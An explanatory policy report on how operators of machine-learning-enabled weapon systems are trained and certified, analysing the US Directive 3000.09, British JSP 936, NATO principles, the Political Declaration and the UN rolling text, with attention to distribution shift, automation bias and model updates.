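# Training and certifying operators of machine-learning-enabled weapon systems

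## Learned weapon systems and the people who operate them

A learned weapon system uses a model trained on data, instead of rules that programmers wrote, to do part of the work of finding, classifying, tracking or engaging targets. Armed forces use such models in drones, in loitering munitions (small aircraft that circle over an area and then dive onto a target) and in software that proposes targets for other weapons. People still operate these systems, and they need training to know when to trust the model's output, when to stop the weapon and how to carry on without it. Certification is a formal statement by a responsible body that a person, crew or system meets a set standard.

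### What the model does

Machine learning can take over several distinct jobs in an attack, and many weapons use it for only one or two of them.

Detection means noticing something of interest in an image or signal. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in 2017, applies machine learning to video from surveillance drones. It picks out objects much faster than human analysts can, according to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by ARI, a US advocacy group that wants Congress to guarantee human involvement in lethal decisions. Classification labels the object, for example as a "tank" or "truck". Ukraine already routinely uses automatic target recognition, which combines detection and classification, in its war with Russia, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS.

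Tracking means following the same object as it moves. The US company Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones do this when they run on its Lattice software, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026). Terminal guidance steers the weapon over the last stretch before the target. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 quadcopter attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators chose the targets on their screens, and each drone could correct its own course after losing the radio link.

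In target nomination, software proposes targets and a human staff decides what to do with them. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and became a formal US program in March 2026, works this way. US forces used it in the war with Iran, where they had struck more than 13,000 targets by 9 April 2026, including about 1,000 on the first day, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. That count covers all targets struck, whether or not software proposed them.

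Target-nomination software is separate from the munition, but CSIS argues that US policy should still treat it as a weapon system because the choice of target happens there. This argument is persuasive for training, because an analyst who approves an entry on a target list needs to know the model's typical errors as much as a drone pilot who sees a box drawn around a vehicle.

The large general-purpose models behind chatbots play a smaller part so far. According to press reports, Maven includes one of them, Anthropic's Claude. There is no public evidence that the Department of Defense runs any such model within an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

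### Written rules and trained models

Automated weapons are decades older than modern machine learning. The US Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air-defence system run on if-then rules written by engineers. A rule might classify any object above a certain speed on a certain flight path as a missile. Such rules can be wrong, and Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But engineers can read the rules afterwards and trace why the system acted as it did.

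Developers train a model on a large set of examples instead of writing its rules. People label the examples, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. A model trained to recognise tanks relies on whatever patterns happened to separate the tank pictures from the rest, which may include the colour of the soil, and it contains no rule for identifying a tank that anyone can read. ARI also describes learned systems as non-deterministic, but this overstates the contrast with hand-written rules, because a fixed image-recognition model will normally give the same answer to the same image.

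A Patriot instructor can, in principle, explain the rule the system uses to classify something as a missile, but an instructor for a system that uses a trained model has mostly a test record to offer. That record shows how often the model was right on particular targets, in particular light and weather, and over particular ground.

A system's track record is a good guide only while new cases resemble the old ones. A model returns an answer for almost any image, including images unlike anything in its training data, and its accuracy on those can fall steeply. This mismatch between training data and the data in use is called distribution shift. In one documented case, Maven's image-recognition component, which had been trained on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan, proved of little use when US staff applied it to Ukraine in 2022 to track the movement of refugees. The model had no bug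 in the ordinary sense, but it was not designed for images of Ukraine, and staff had to add satellite images of the country to its training data.

ARI concludes that neither operators nor current systems can reliably identify such failures as they happen. The Maven case is better evidence that these failures happen than that people miss them, since people did notice and had time to repair the model. A crew with a few seconds to judge one target is in a worse position. They may get no warning like the shaking or overheating of a failing engine, because a misclassified tractor can appear on the screen with the same box and label as a real armoured vehicle.

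An enemy can also cause these errors deliberately. Researchers have put strips of tape on a stop sign so that an image-recognition system classified it as a speed-limit sign. Their experiment shows that the weakness exists, but not how often armies exploit it. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training examples so that the model learns a mistake before anyone fields it. Deliberate deception is worse for an operator than bad luck in one respect, because the enemy will look for cases the model gets wrong and produce more of them.

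### Who decides what

The usual terms for control over these weapons come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous system designed to let the operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and home in on them by itself.

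Writers often call the semi-autonomous case "human in the loop", the supervised case "human on the loop" and the unsupervised case "human out of the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that these categories depend on the operator's part in choosing targets, not on how advanced the technology is. Autonomy and machine learning are therefore separate properties. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that hunts radar transmitters, was arguably autonomous long before today's trained models. Anduril's Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack. Just Security concludes that policy determines the category as much as engineering does. A change in standing orders could thus move an operator from selecting targets to watching a machine select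 them, with no change to the aircraft.

The directive's categories are harder to apply in the field. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific target group", but a type of tank is not. Just Security points out that it is unsettled whether a drone swarm sent against a formation may attack the tanks individually if they scatter before it arrives. Jamming makes the distinction even less clear. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) describes AI-guided drones in Ukraine that can increasingly choose their own targets under Russian jamming.

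Observers also disagree about whether anyone has fielded full autonomy. Ukrainian intelligence has called Russia's V2U loitering munition autonomous, and the munition can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. CSIS says in one passage that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. CSIS requires that a machine plan its own route and choose how to strike, whereas the American definition requires only that it select and engage targets.

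The definitions may change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. No new text appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the 2023 wording is still the one to use.

Four roles surround the weapon, and each carries different decisions.

- The **commander** authorises the use of the weapon: whether to use it at all, where, for how long, against what and under which rules of engagement.
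- The **operator** runs the weapon or its platform. With a semi-autonomous weapon the operator selects the target.
- The **supervisor** is an operator whose weapon selects and engages by itself. The supervisor's decision is whether to interrupt.
- The **maintainer** keeps the hardware and software in working order and decides whether the equipment is fit for use. Maintainers have no say over targets, but they may be the first to know that a new version of the model is on board.

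Supervision may be the hardest of these jobs to do well, because it depends on having enough time. ARI estimates that a person needs at least about three seconds to get even a rough grasp of a situation, and benefits from having up to about seven. These figures rest partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, so they are better treated as an order of magnitude than as a standard for weapons.

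Teams may divide the roles differently. According to CSIS, a typical strike with a small first-person-view drone in Ukraine takes three to six people: a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. The commander sits with the crew and judges the individual target. The US military is still deciding which career fields such operators belong to. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November 2026 set 4 December as the date for directing the services on career fields and ratings for robotics.

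People who make decisions with a machine's help can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output against other available evidence, or to miss what the machine does not report. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgement. An instructor who dwells on a model's mistakes counters automation bias but risks causing algorithm aversion, so instructors have to teach operators to adjust their trust to the situation.

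### Training, qualification and certification

People use the terms for an operator's preparation loosely, and official texts do not always help. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 refers to certifying that operators have been trained, to safety certification for weapons, and to certification for the staff who test them. Four things need to be distinguished.

| | Applies to | What it establishes | What can undo it |
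|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A person or a group | Instruction and practice took place | Forgetting |
| Individual qualification | One person | The person met a set standard for a role | Too long without practice or a check |
| Crew certification | People who work as a team | The team met a set standard together | A change of members, or too long without a check |
| System certification | Hardware and software | The weapon met set standards in tests | A change to the weapon or to the conditions of use |

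Training soldiers, qualifying them individually, forming them into a competent crew and testing the weapon are separate steps, and success in one does not guarantee success in another. A soldier can finish a course and fail the test at the end of it. Several qualified soldiers can make a poor crew if, for example, the person watching the sensor feed does not tell the commander about a doubt before the commander decides. A weapon can pass its trials with expert operators and then go to a unit whose people have never seen it fail.

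A weapon system and its operators' training become outdated at different speeds, and machine learning makes this old problem worse. The Department of Defense requires new testing when a fielded system changes, and it also requires testers to confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Fast updates make sense against an enemy who adapts, but each one can alter the behaviour that operators have learned to expect.

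What an operator knows about a model's errors applies to one version of the model, under the conditions in which the operator learned it, and both can change without anyone telling the operator. Suppose an operator has learned over months that the model mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles when the sun is low, and so rightly overrules it at dusk. Developers then retrain the model on more pictures of farmland. The tractor error disappears, but a new one appears with trucks under snow. The operator goes on overruling the model at dusk, when its outputs are now correct, and accepts wrong outputs in winter. Much the same can happen without an update if the unit moves to another region or the enemy starts using a new decoy.

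## What the US directive on autonomous weapons requires of operator training

The US rules on training operators take up only a few sentences of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved in January 2023. The directive requires the armed services to train operators and to certify that they have done so. It does not set a syllabus, a pass mark or an expiry date for certifications. Officials outside the service must check the training only for certain autonomous weapons, and most weapons that use machine learning today are probably not among them.

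The directive applies to armed systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, mines, and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It probably excludes a small drone that a pilot flies all the way into a target, but probably covers the same drone if a model takes over for the last stretch of the flight.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Target-nomination software such as Maven seems to fall under this exclusion, so the directive does not guarantee training for analysts who approve entries on a target list. CSIS proposes a wider definition, with doctrine and training to match.

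### Which duties apply to which weapons

| Paragraph | Who must act | Duty | Weapons covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2.a | The whole department | Establish training, doctrine and procedures for each system; make controls and displays understandable to trained operators | All |
| 2.4 | Under Secretary of Defense for Personnel and Readiness | Set and oversee policy on training individuals, units and staffs | All |
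| 2.9.b(7) | Military departments, Special Operations Command, defence agencies | Certify that operators have had training | All |
| 2.9.b(8) | Military departments, Special Operations Command, defence agencies | Establish training and review it periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the system can and cannot do | All |
| 2.12.a | Combatant commanders | Use the weapon consistently with its operators' training | All |
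| 4.1.d(1) | Three senior officials | Verify before fielding that training, displays and doctrine demonstrably allow human judgement and lawful use | Autonomous weapons that need senior review |
| 4.1.d(4) | Three senior officials | Verify before fielding that adequate training exists, that someone reviews it periodically and that operators and commanders use it | Autonomous weapons that need senior review |
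| 4.1.d(5) | Three senior officials | Verify before fielding that trained operators can readily understand the displays and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Autonomous weapons that need senior review |

Paragraph 1.2.a requires testing and training together to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, will stay within the time and area its commander intended, and is robust enough to keep failures few and limited. A weapon with a known weakness could therefore pass partly because its operators have learned to handle that weakness. If they forget what they learned, or the weakness changes, there is less reason for that confidence.

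The directive requires controls and displays to be "readily understandable to trained operators", so whether they meet the standard also depends on the training. A screen that confuses untrained people can meet it if the course is long enough for operators to learn to read the screen easily. The directive does not define a trained operator.

The directive requires certification of operators only in paragraph 2.9.b(7). A service must certify that its operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures, so that they can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and obey the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. A strict service could treat the exercise of judgement as a result it has to test, but the paragraph only requires it to certify that training took place, not to examine anyone, alone or as part of a crew.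 The paragraph does not cover commanders.

Paragraph 2.9.b(8), which does mention commanders, comes closest to requiring lessons on how a model fails. It requires training to explain the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do. The directive defines failure broadly, to include human error, poor interaction between person and machine, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. A course on limitations that followed this definition would have to cover far more than malfunctions.

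Paragraph 2.12.a applies to the combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in a region or a field such as special operations. They must use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing, its certification and the training of its operators. On a plain reading, this forbids a commander from giving the weapon to an untrained crew or using it for a task the crew has never practised.

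### The senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon that needs senior review must be approved twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The checks before development cover the design, the testing plans and the law, but not training. Training is checked only before fielding, when the weapon is largely finished and changing it to suit the operators costs more.

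A service's own certification is not enough to pass the review before fielding. The officials must verify a demonstration that training, together with the weapon's displays and doctrine, lets people exercise judgement. The directive does not describe this demonstration, so a service could run a trial with ordinary soldiers and planted model errors, or a much easier one with the developer's own staff.

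Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four groups of weapons from this review:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons** with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
- **Supervised defensive weapons** that protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they select and engage only equipment and not people.
- **Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels** on operations, again only against equipment.
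- **Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force** against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is probably the most important one for machine learning. In these weapons, trained models can do nearly everything except select the target. Operators therefore depend heavily on the model's output, but no senior official has to check how well they understand it.

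Exempting these uses is understandable because either a person selects the target or the weapon defends people and equipment against attacks that may leave no time to deliberate. But the operator's job can still be hard when the risk of unintended attacks is low on paper. The supervisor of an air-defence weapon may have seconds to notice a wrong classification, and in 2003 Patriot systems attacked friendly aircraft while serving in broadly the kind of defensive role that the directive exempts.

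Departmental guidance must require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. The directive does not require the department to publish these records. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through review. Outsiders therefore cannot count the exempt weapons or check what operator training accompanied them.

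Paragraph 4.2 allows the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, at the request of any one of the four officials involved. The waiver removes the outside check on training but leaves the general duties in place, so a service that fields a weapon under it must still certify the operators. The service may struggle to do so honestly if the weapon arrives before anyone has written a course.

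Congress has since required the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, according to the text of *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last, but it need not include how the operators will be trained in the meantime.

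### What the directive leaves open

The directive does not specify what a course must cover beyond the general subjects already mentioned. It sets no minimum hours, test or pass mark, no interval at which operators must practise, and no expiry date for certification. Services must review the course "periodically", but operators who have already taken it need not return.

The directive is more specific about the people who test weapons than about those who operate them. Paragraph 2.3.f requires the under secretary for research and engineering to develop and maintain certification processes and curricula for testing staff. Each service must certify that its operators have been trained, but the directive does not require anyone to develop a certification process for them.

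The directive's brevity is reasonable for course content, because it sets policy for the whole department and a single syllabus could not suit both a ship's missile crew and an infantryman with a drone. The services normally write detailed training standards for their own equipment, and the policy official in paragraph 2.4 can add common rules. The brevity is harder to justify for the length of a certification or the need for a test, because the directive could set a general rule on either and leave the details to each service.

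Another problem is that the goal, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has lacked a clear definition, as Liang (2026) pointed out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* for the Arms Control Association. Some flexibility is reasonable because the right amount of human involvement differs between a missile defence system and a drone hunting vehicles. But a training officer needs to know what an operator must be able to do by the end of the course. Under the same wording, one service could certify operators only if they spot a planted misclassification within five seconds, while another could certify them for reciting the steps to switch the weapon off.

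### When the software changes

The directive covers changes to a weapon in much more detail than changes to what its operators need to know. Paragraph 3.c requires that changes made after a weapon's first operational trials be tested to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. Testers must also look for new "operating states" (conditions the system can be in), and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order further trials of each one. Other clauses require monitoring for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more tests.

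None of these clauses mentions operators' training. Training gets a fresh outside check only when a weapon goes through a new senior review. Under paragraphs 1.2.c(2) and 4.1.a, that requires the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures to differ "substantially" from those of the approved version, enough to put the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval. A working group of officials can advise on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but only if a service or agency asks.

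| What happens to the weapon | Testing of the change | New senior check on training |
|---|---|---|
| An approved autonomous weapon gets a small model update | Yes | No |
| An approved autonomous weapon changes beyond the scope of its approval | Yes | Yes |
| A semi-autonomous weapon gets a very different model but stays semi-autonomous | Yes | No |
| A semi-autonomous weapon gains an autonomous mode that is not exempt | Yes | Yes |

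The most troubling case is a semi-autonomous weapon that receives a very different recognition model. As long as an operator still selects the targets, the developer could replace the entire model without any senior official reviewing the operators' training, even though nearly everything they had learned about the old model's mistakes would no longer apply.

Testing may not reveal what operators need to know either. An update might only replace one misclassification with another, such as mistaking tractors for trucks in snow. The weapon would still search, track and attack as before, so it may have no new operating state, and its off switch would still work. The update could pass a test that concentrates on those features. The directive does call for testers to identify "other relevant changes", and a careful team would include a new pattern of errors, but no clause requires anyone to tell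 the crew about it.

Two of the general duties could close part of this gap if the department read them strictly. A service certifies that operators know "system capabilities", which arguably means only the system as it is now, so a major update would cancel the certification. A combatant commander must use a weapon consistently with its operators' training, and so could refuse a new version until the crew had learned it. Both readings are reasonable, but the directive states neither, and a commander under pressure to use the latest model has little reason to choose a reading that delays its use.

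Before fielding a weapon, officials must verify that developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive does not require anyone to show that a service can retrain its crews at the same speed.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, before most of today's machine-learning weapons existed. Its training requirements were almost the same as those in the 2023 version. The services had to certify that operators had been trained and to review training periodically, and senior officials had to confirm before fielding that adequate training was available and in use. The 2023 version made small changes, such as extending the training to rules of engagement that are "reasonably expected to be applicable".

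Most of the 2023 changes concerned the technology. The department added tests for AI, a requirement for quick reprogramming, monitoring after fielding and an explicit rule on when a modified weapon needs a new review. Displays must now make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. The department also added its AI principles. Under one of them, "relevant personnel" should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how developers built it. This could support better courses on machine learning, though the directive does not specify whether operators count as relevant personnel.

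A few requirements became looser:

- **Retesting.** The 2012 version required a regression test after software changes, which means repeating earlier tests to see whether something that used to work has broken. The 2023 version asks for the "best-available" methods instead, and the wording gives the test director more say over which changes need testing.
- **Lost communications.** The 2012 version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that a weapon cut off from its operator would not choose new targets. The 2023 version has no such sentence, although a weapon meant to do this would count as autonomous by definition.
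- **Legal review.** The 2012 waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, but a separate paragraph still tells the services to carry out legal reviews.
- **Exemptions.** The 2023 version added the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed version of the robot dog Spot.

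In the 2023 revision, the department recognised that AI called for new kinds of testing but left operator certification almost exactly as it had been. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an official news article, wrote that the core of the directive "remains unchanged". Human Rights Watch, one of the department's main critics, agreed in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) that the new text did not radically change the policy, but considered it an inadequate answer to the ethical, legal and security risks.

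### The revision ordered in 2026

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. Three months after that deadline, the update does not appear to be public. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update without publishing it, since the memorandum does not order publication. The 2023 version was cleared for public release.

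The memorandum also requires annual reviews, which would keep the policy closer to the technology than it was when more than ten years passed between the first two versions. But a model can change many times between reviews, so a rule triggered by each important update would probably help operators more than revising the rules every year.

The memorandum also ordered an AI for National Security Curriculum within 120 days, or by 3 October 2026. The Secretary of War (the administration's current title for the defence secretary) and the Director of National Intelligence are to develop and implement it together. It should teach relevant personnel to use AI systems in line with official guidance and keep them informed about the latest AI, including its capabilities and limitations. The plan is for general education across the military and the intelligence agencies, so a soldier could learn that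 image-recognition models fail on unfamiliar data and still not know which vehicles the model in his own drone confuses.

Another part of the memorandum may matter more for updates. The government must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that US forces depend on without federal knowledge and approval. Someone in the government should therefore know about every important update before it arrives. Officials could then warn crews and decide whether they need more training, but the memorandum does not require them to do either.

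Supporters and critics of the memorandum have argued mainly about speed. The White House says earlier administrations burdened the military with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors adopted AI with little regard for human oversight. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the memorandum and called on Congress to strengthen the AI provisions of the next defence bill. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the US privacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's references to civil liberties as lip service.

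The objection most relevant to operators came from the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego, who warned in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid revision could put US troops, allies and partners at risk (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the department would limit the danger if it fielded weapons faster, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to use their judgement. Shorter testing would also harm training, because testers would probably find fewer of the errors that instructors need to teach operators about.

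### Proposals in the defence bill

Congress could settle some of these questions in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the yearly law that sets US defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026. According to Liang, the draft supports the military's use of autonomous weapons, and even urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, but puts more precise limits on it.

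The Senate draft would write the existing review process into law, so the department could no longer drop it by revising its own directive. It also sets out in more detail what human judgement requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and would have to receive enough data to monitor it. The weapon would have to record how it selected its targets. These requirements would give training officers a clearer list of what to teach, since operators need practice in taking manual control as well as a weapon that allows it.

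Liang does not mention a syllabus, a test or an expiry date for operators' certification. Three other provisions in the bill relate to training less directly. One would create a central collection of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) also lists this collection among the bill's main AI measures. Instructors could use real incidents from it if they had access. Another provision would require the Pentagon to assess how using AI affects "essential warfighter skills", including whether people keep them. The third would make a new command for robotics and autonomous systems responsible for joint training.

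The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon but covers more kinds of software. According to JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1513 would order the Pentagon to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, for autonomous weapons and for AI that supports or influences decisions about the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes wording that includes software for target development and for recommending attacks, so the revised policies would cover target-nomination software such as Maven. If the Pentagon then applied the directive's training requirements to that software, the analysts who approve targets would also need certification.

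The Senate's limits have support from both parties, at least in committee. They largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted them into the draft. They also borrow from the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June. Liang links interest in the limits to unease about the administration's changes to AI policy, including Hegseth's January order that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. The argument for the House approach is that a detailed law is slow to amend and could hold back a technology that changes every few months. That argument has some force against a fixed training syllabus but little against a requirement to test operators.

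The Senate draft's stricter rules could also be hard to enforce. The draft relies on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to make sure that weapons work in realistic conditions, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

None of these provisions appears to be law as of early December 2026. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a Senate vote to move towards debate on the bill failed on 14 July (50 in favour, 46 against) and that the Senate took another procedural step on 27 July. The House bill has gone to the floor, but the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists no compromise between the two chambers.

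The administration is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent reported that the Pentagon wants it to begin work by 1 October 2027 and to have some of the powers of a military service. The 2023 directive assigns the duty of certifying operators to the military departments, defence agencies and Special Operations Command, which already has such powers. Other combatant commands only have to use weapons in line with the training that others have certified. Unless the revised directive or the new law changes this, Autonomous Warfare Command would have no duty under the directive to certify weapon operators.

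## Training requirements in allied and international policy

Like the US directive, British policy and the main international texts start from the idea that people who use military AI should understand what it can do and where it fails. Britain describes what the training should cover in more detail than the United States does. But neither British policy nor the international texts set a test that every operator must pass or automatically require crews to retrain when a new version of a model is introduced.

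### Britain's policy on dependable AI

The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, applies to AI across the armed forces and the ministry, from personnel software to weapons. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones.

The policy covers more people than the US directive. Its scope includes decision-support tools and object-recognition software for surveillance, so it probably covers analysts who work with target-nomination software, whom the US directive seems to leave out. Its "end users" include operators, maintainers, trainers and support staff, whatever their rank.

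Paragraph 129 is the most useful passage for an instructor. It says that users, and the people who decide whether to use a system, need training both to operate it and to "calibrate their trust" in it, relying on it more in conditions where it performs well and less where it does not. It describes as essential training in a wide variety of scenarios, including edge cases (situations at the limits of what the system can handle) that strain the crew and make them fall back on other ways of working. A drone crew might practise an attack in which the model loses the target in smoke and the pilot has to finish or abandon the attack by hand. The US directive does not mention this kind of practice. However, the paragraph contains neither "must" nor "should", so it is unclear how far it binds anyone.

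JSP 936 is vaguer about the standard people have to reach. A nominated person in each major defence organisation is responsible for ensuring that staff who work with AI are "suitably qualified and experienced". Staff must receive training and supervision until they have "sufficient competence", and the organisation must bring in outside help if it lacks the competence. The supervision rule is easier to follow in a headquarters than in a trench, where a newcomer may be the only person looking at the screen.

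When the ministry published the policy, it had no set competency profiles for AI-specific roles. It noted that most of the roles already existed and that their competencies might need to be re-assessed. An air-defence operator would therefore have to meet the existing standard for air-defence operators, plus any additions for AI.

The policy is stricter about software updates. Testers must check both the old and new behaviours of a new version, partly to catch "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an ability it had. Users must take part in testing software updates and retrained models. Each model must also come with information that lets people judge the risks of using it. This information should include the model's known errors and weaknesses.

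These rules would give an instructor much of the material for a lesson on a new version, but no clause requires anyone to teach that lesson. The few users who helped with the tests might know about a new error long before the rest of the force. A commander could still justify retraining crews by citing leaders' general duty to make sure that staff "maintain appropriate competencies".

Several people inside the Ministry of Defence check compliance. Each major organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and all had done so by 2025, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Each organisation's executive board must also send a yearly statement on AI ethics, backed by auditable evidence, to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. That statement covers far more than training, so a weak operator course could easily go unnoticed.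 The ministry's general training policy, *JSP 822 governance and management of defence individual training education and skills*, has a separate volume on assurance, which may be a better means of identifying such a course.

*Supporting Resources*, a web page for teams that develop military AI, states that the second part of JSP 936 is not available to the public, so outsiders cannot check its guidance on ethical risk assessment. The Ministry of Defence describes the published part as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", and says that an organisation that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. The policy is therefore a poor guide to the training British operators actually receive.

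### NATO and Australia

In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. None of them is a training requirement. Governability comes closest, because it includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, and operators need practice to do that in time.

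NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board has been developing a certification standard for responsible AI, according to the Ministry of Defence. The standard seems to cover AI systems and how organisations build them, not the people who operate them. JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power in Germany, has published an AI handbook for military leaders and commanders. It explains what AI is, how armed forces can use it and what difficulties it brings. The handbook may help commanders ask better questions about a weapon, but it does not provide a qualification.

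In 2019, Australia presented the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons with a "system of control" in which training is one of several layers, alongside legal review, testing and rules of engagement. With several layers, no single one has to catch every error, but it is also harder to tell how much a state relies on its operators to make up for weaknesses elsewhere.

### The Political Declaration

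The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023 as a set of voluntary commitments. By November of that year, 47 states had endorsed it, according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023). The declaration covers military AI in general, including software that is not used in weapons.

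Under the declaration, endorsing states should train the people who use military AI or approve its use to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make sound judgements in context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The US directive does not mention automation bias.

The declaration's mention of automation bias gives instructors something to measure. They could plant wrong labels in an exercise, count how many trainees follow them, and compare the result with that of a group that has not taken the course. The declaration does not ask states to do this or to report results. For AI that keeps learning or is continuously updated, it asks states to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded, but this check does not cover the operators.

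### The UN text on autonomous weapons

UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the 2023 report of the group of governmental experts concluded that human operators must receive adequate training. From 2024 to 2026, the group worked on a fuller list of elements for a possible agreement, in a draft that delegates call the rolling text.

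The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) recommends training in two clauses. One asks states to provide "appropriate guidance, training and instructions" to operators and the responsible chain of command, so that they understand what the weapon can and cannot do. The other asks states to train personnel to understand their instructions and the weapon's autonomous functions "in the anticipated circumstances of their use". A third clause asks for measures against automation bias but does not link them to training.

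The draft's phrase "anticipated circumstances" is a weak point for weapon systems that use machine learning, because distribution shift often comes from circumstances that nobody anticipated. A state could follow the draft and still teach operators nothing about unfamiliar terrain or new decoys. Britain's call for practice with edge cases addresses this problem better.

The draft also recommends a legal review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, but it does not recommend retraining the operators afterwards. In January 2026 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, consulted observers, including international organisations, campaign groups and states outside the treaty. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that a few of them wanted the text to specify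 that modifications require new training, because AI systems change continuously. A few also objected that the text only recommended training, testing and legal reviews instead of requiring them.

In September the chair softened one of the relevant paragraphs. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records him explaining that understanding is "difficult to ensure", so the text would now ensure only that it "can be understood". This small change matters for training because a state could satisfy the new wording with a clear manual and a well-designed course, even if operators had learned little from them. The earlier wording gave states more reason to test the operators.

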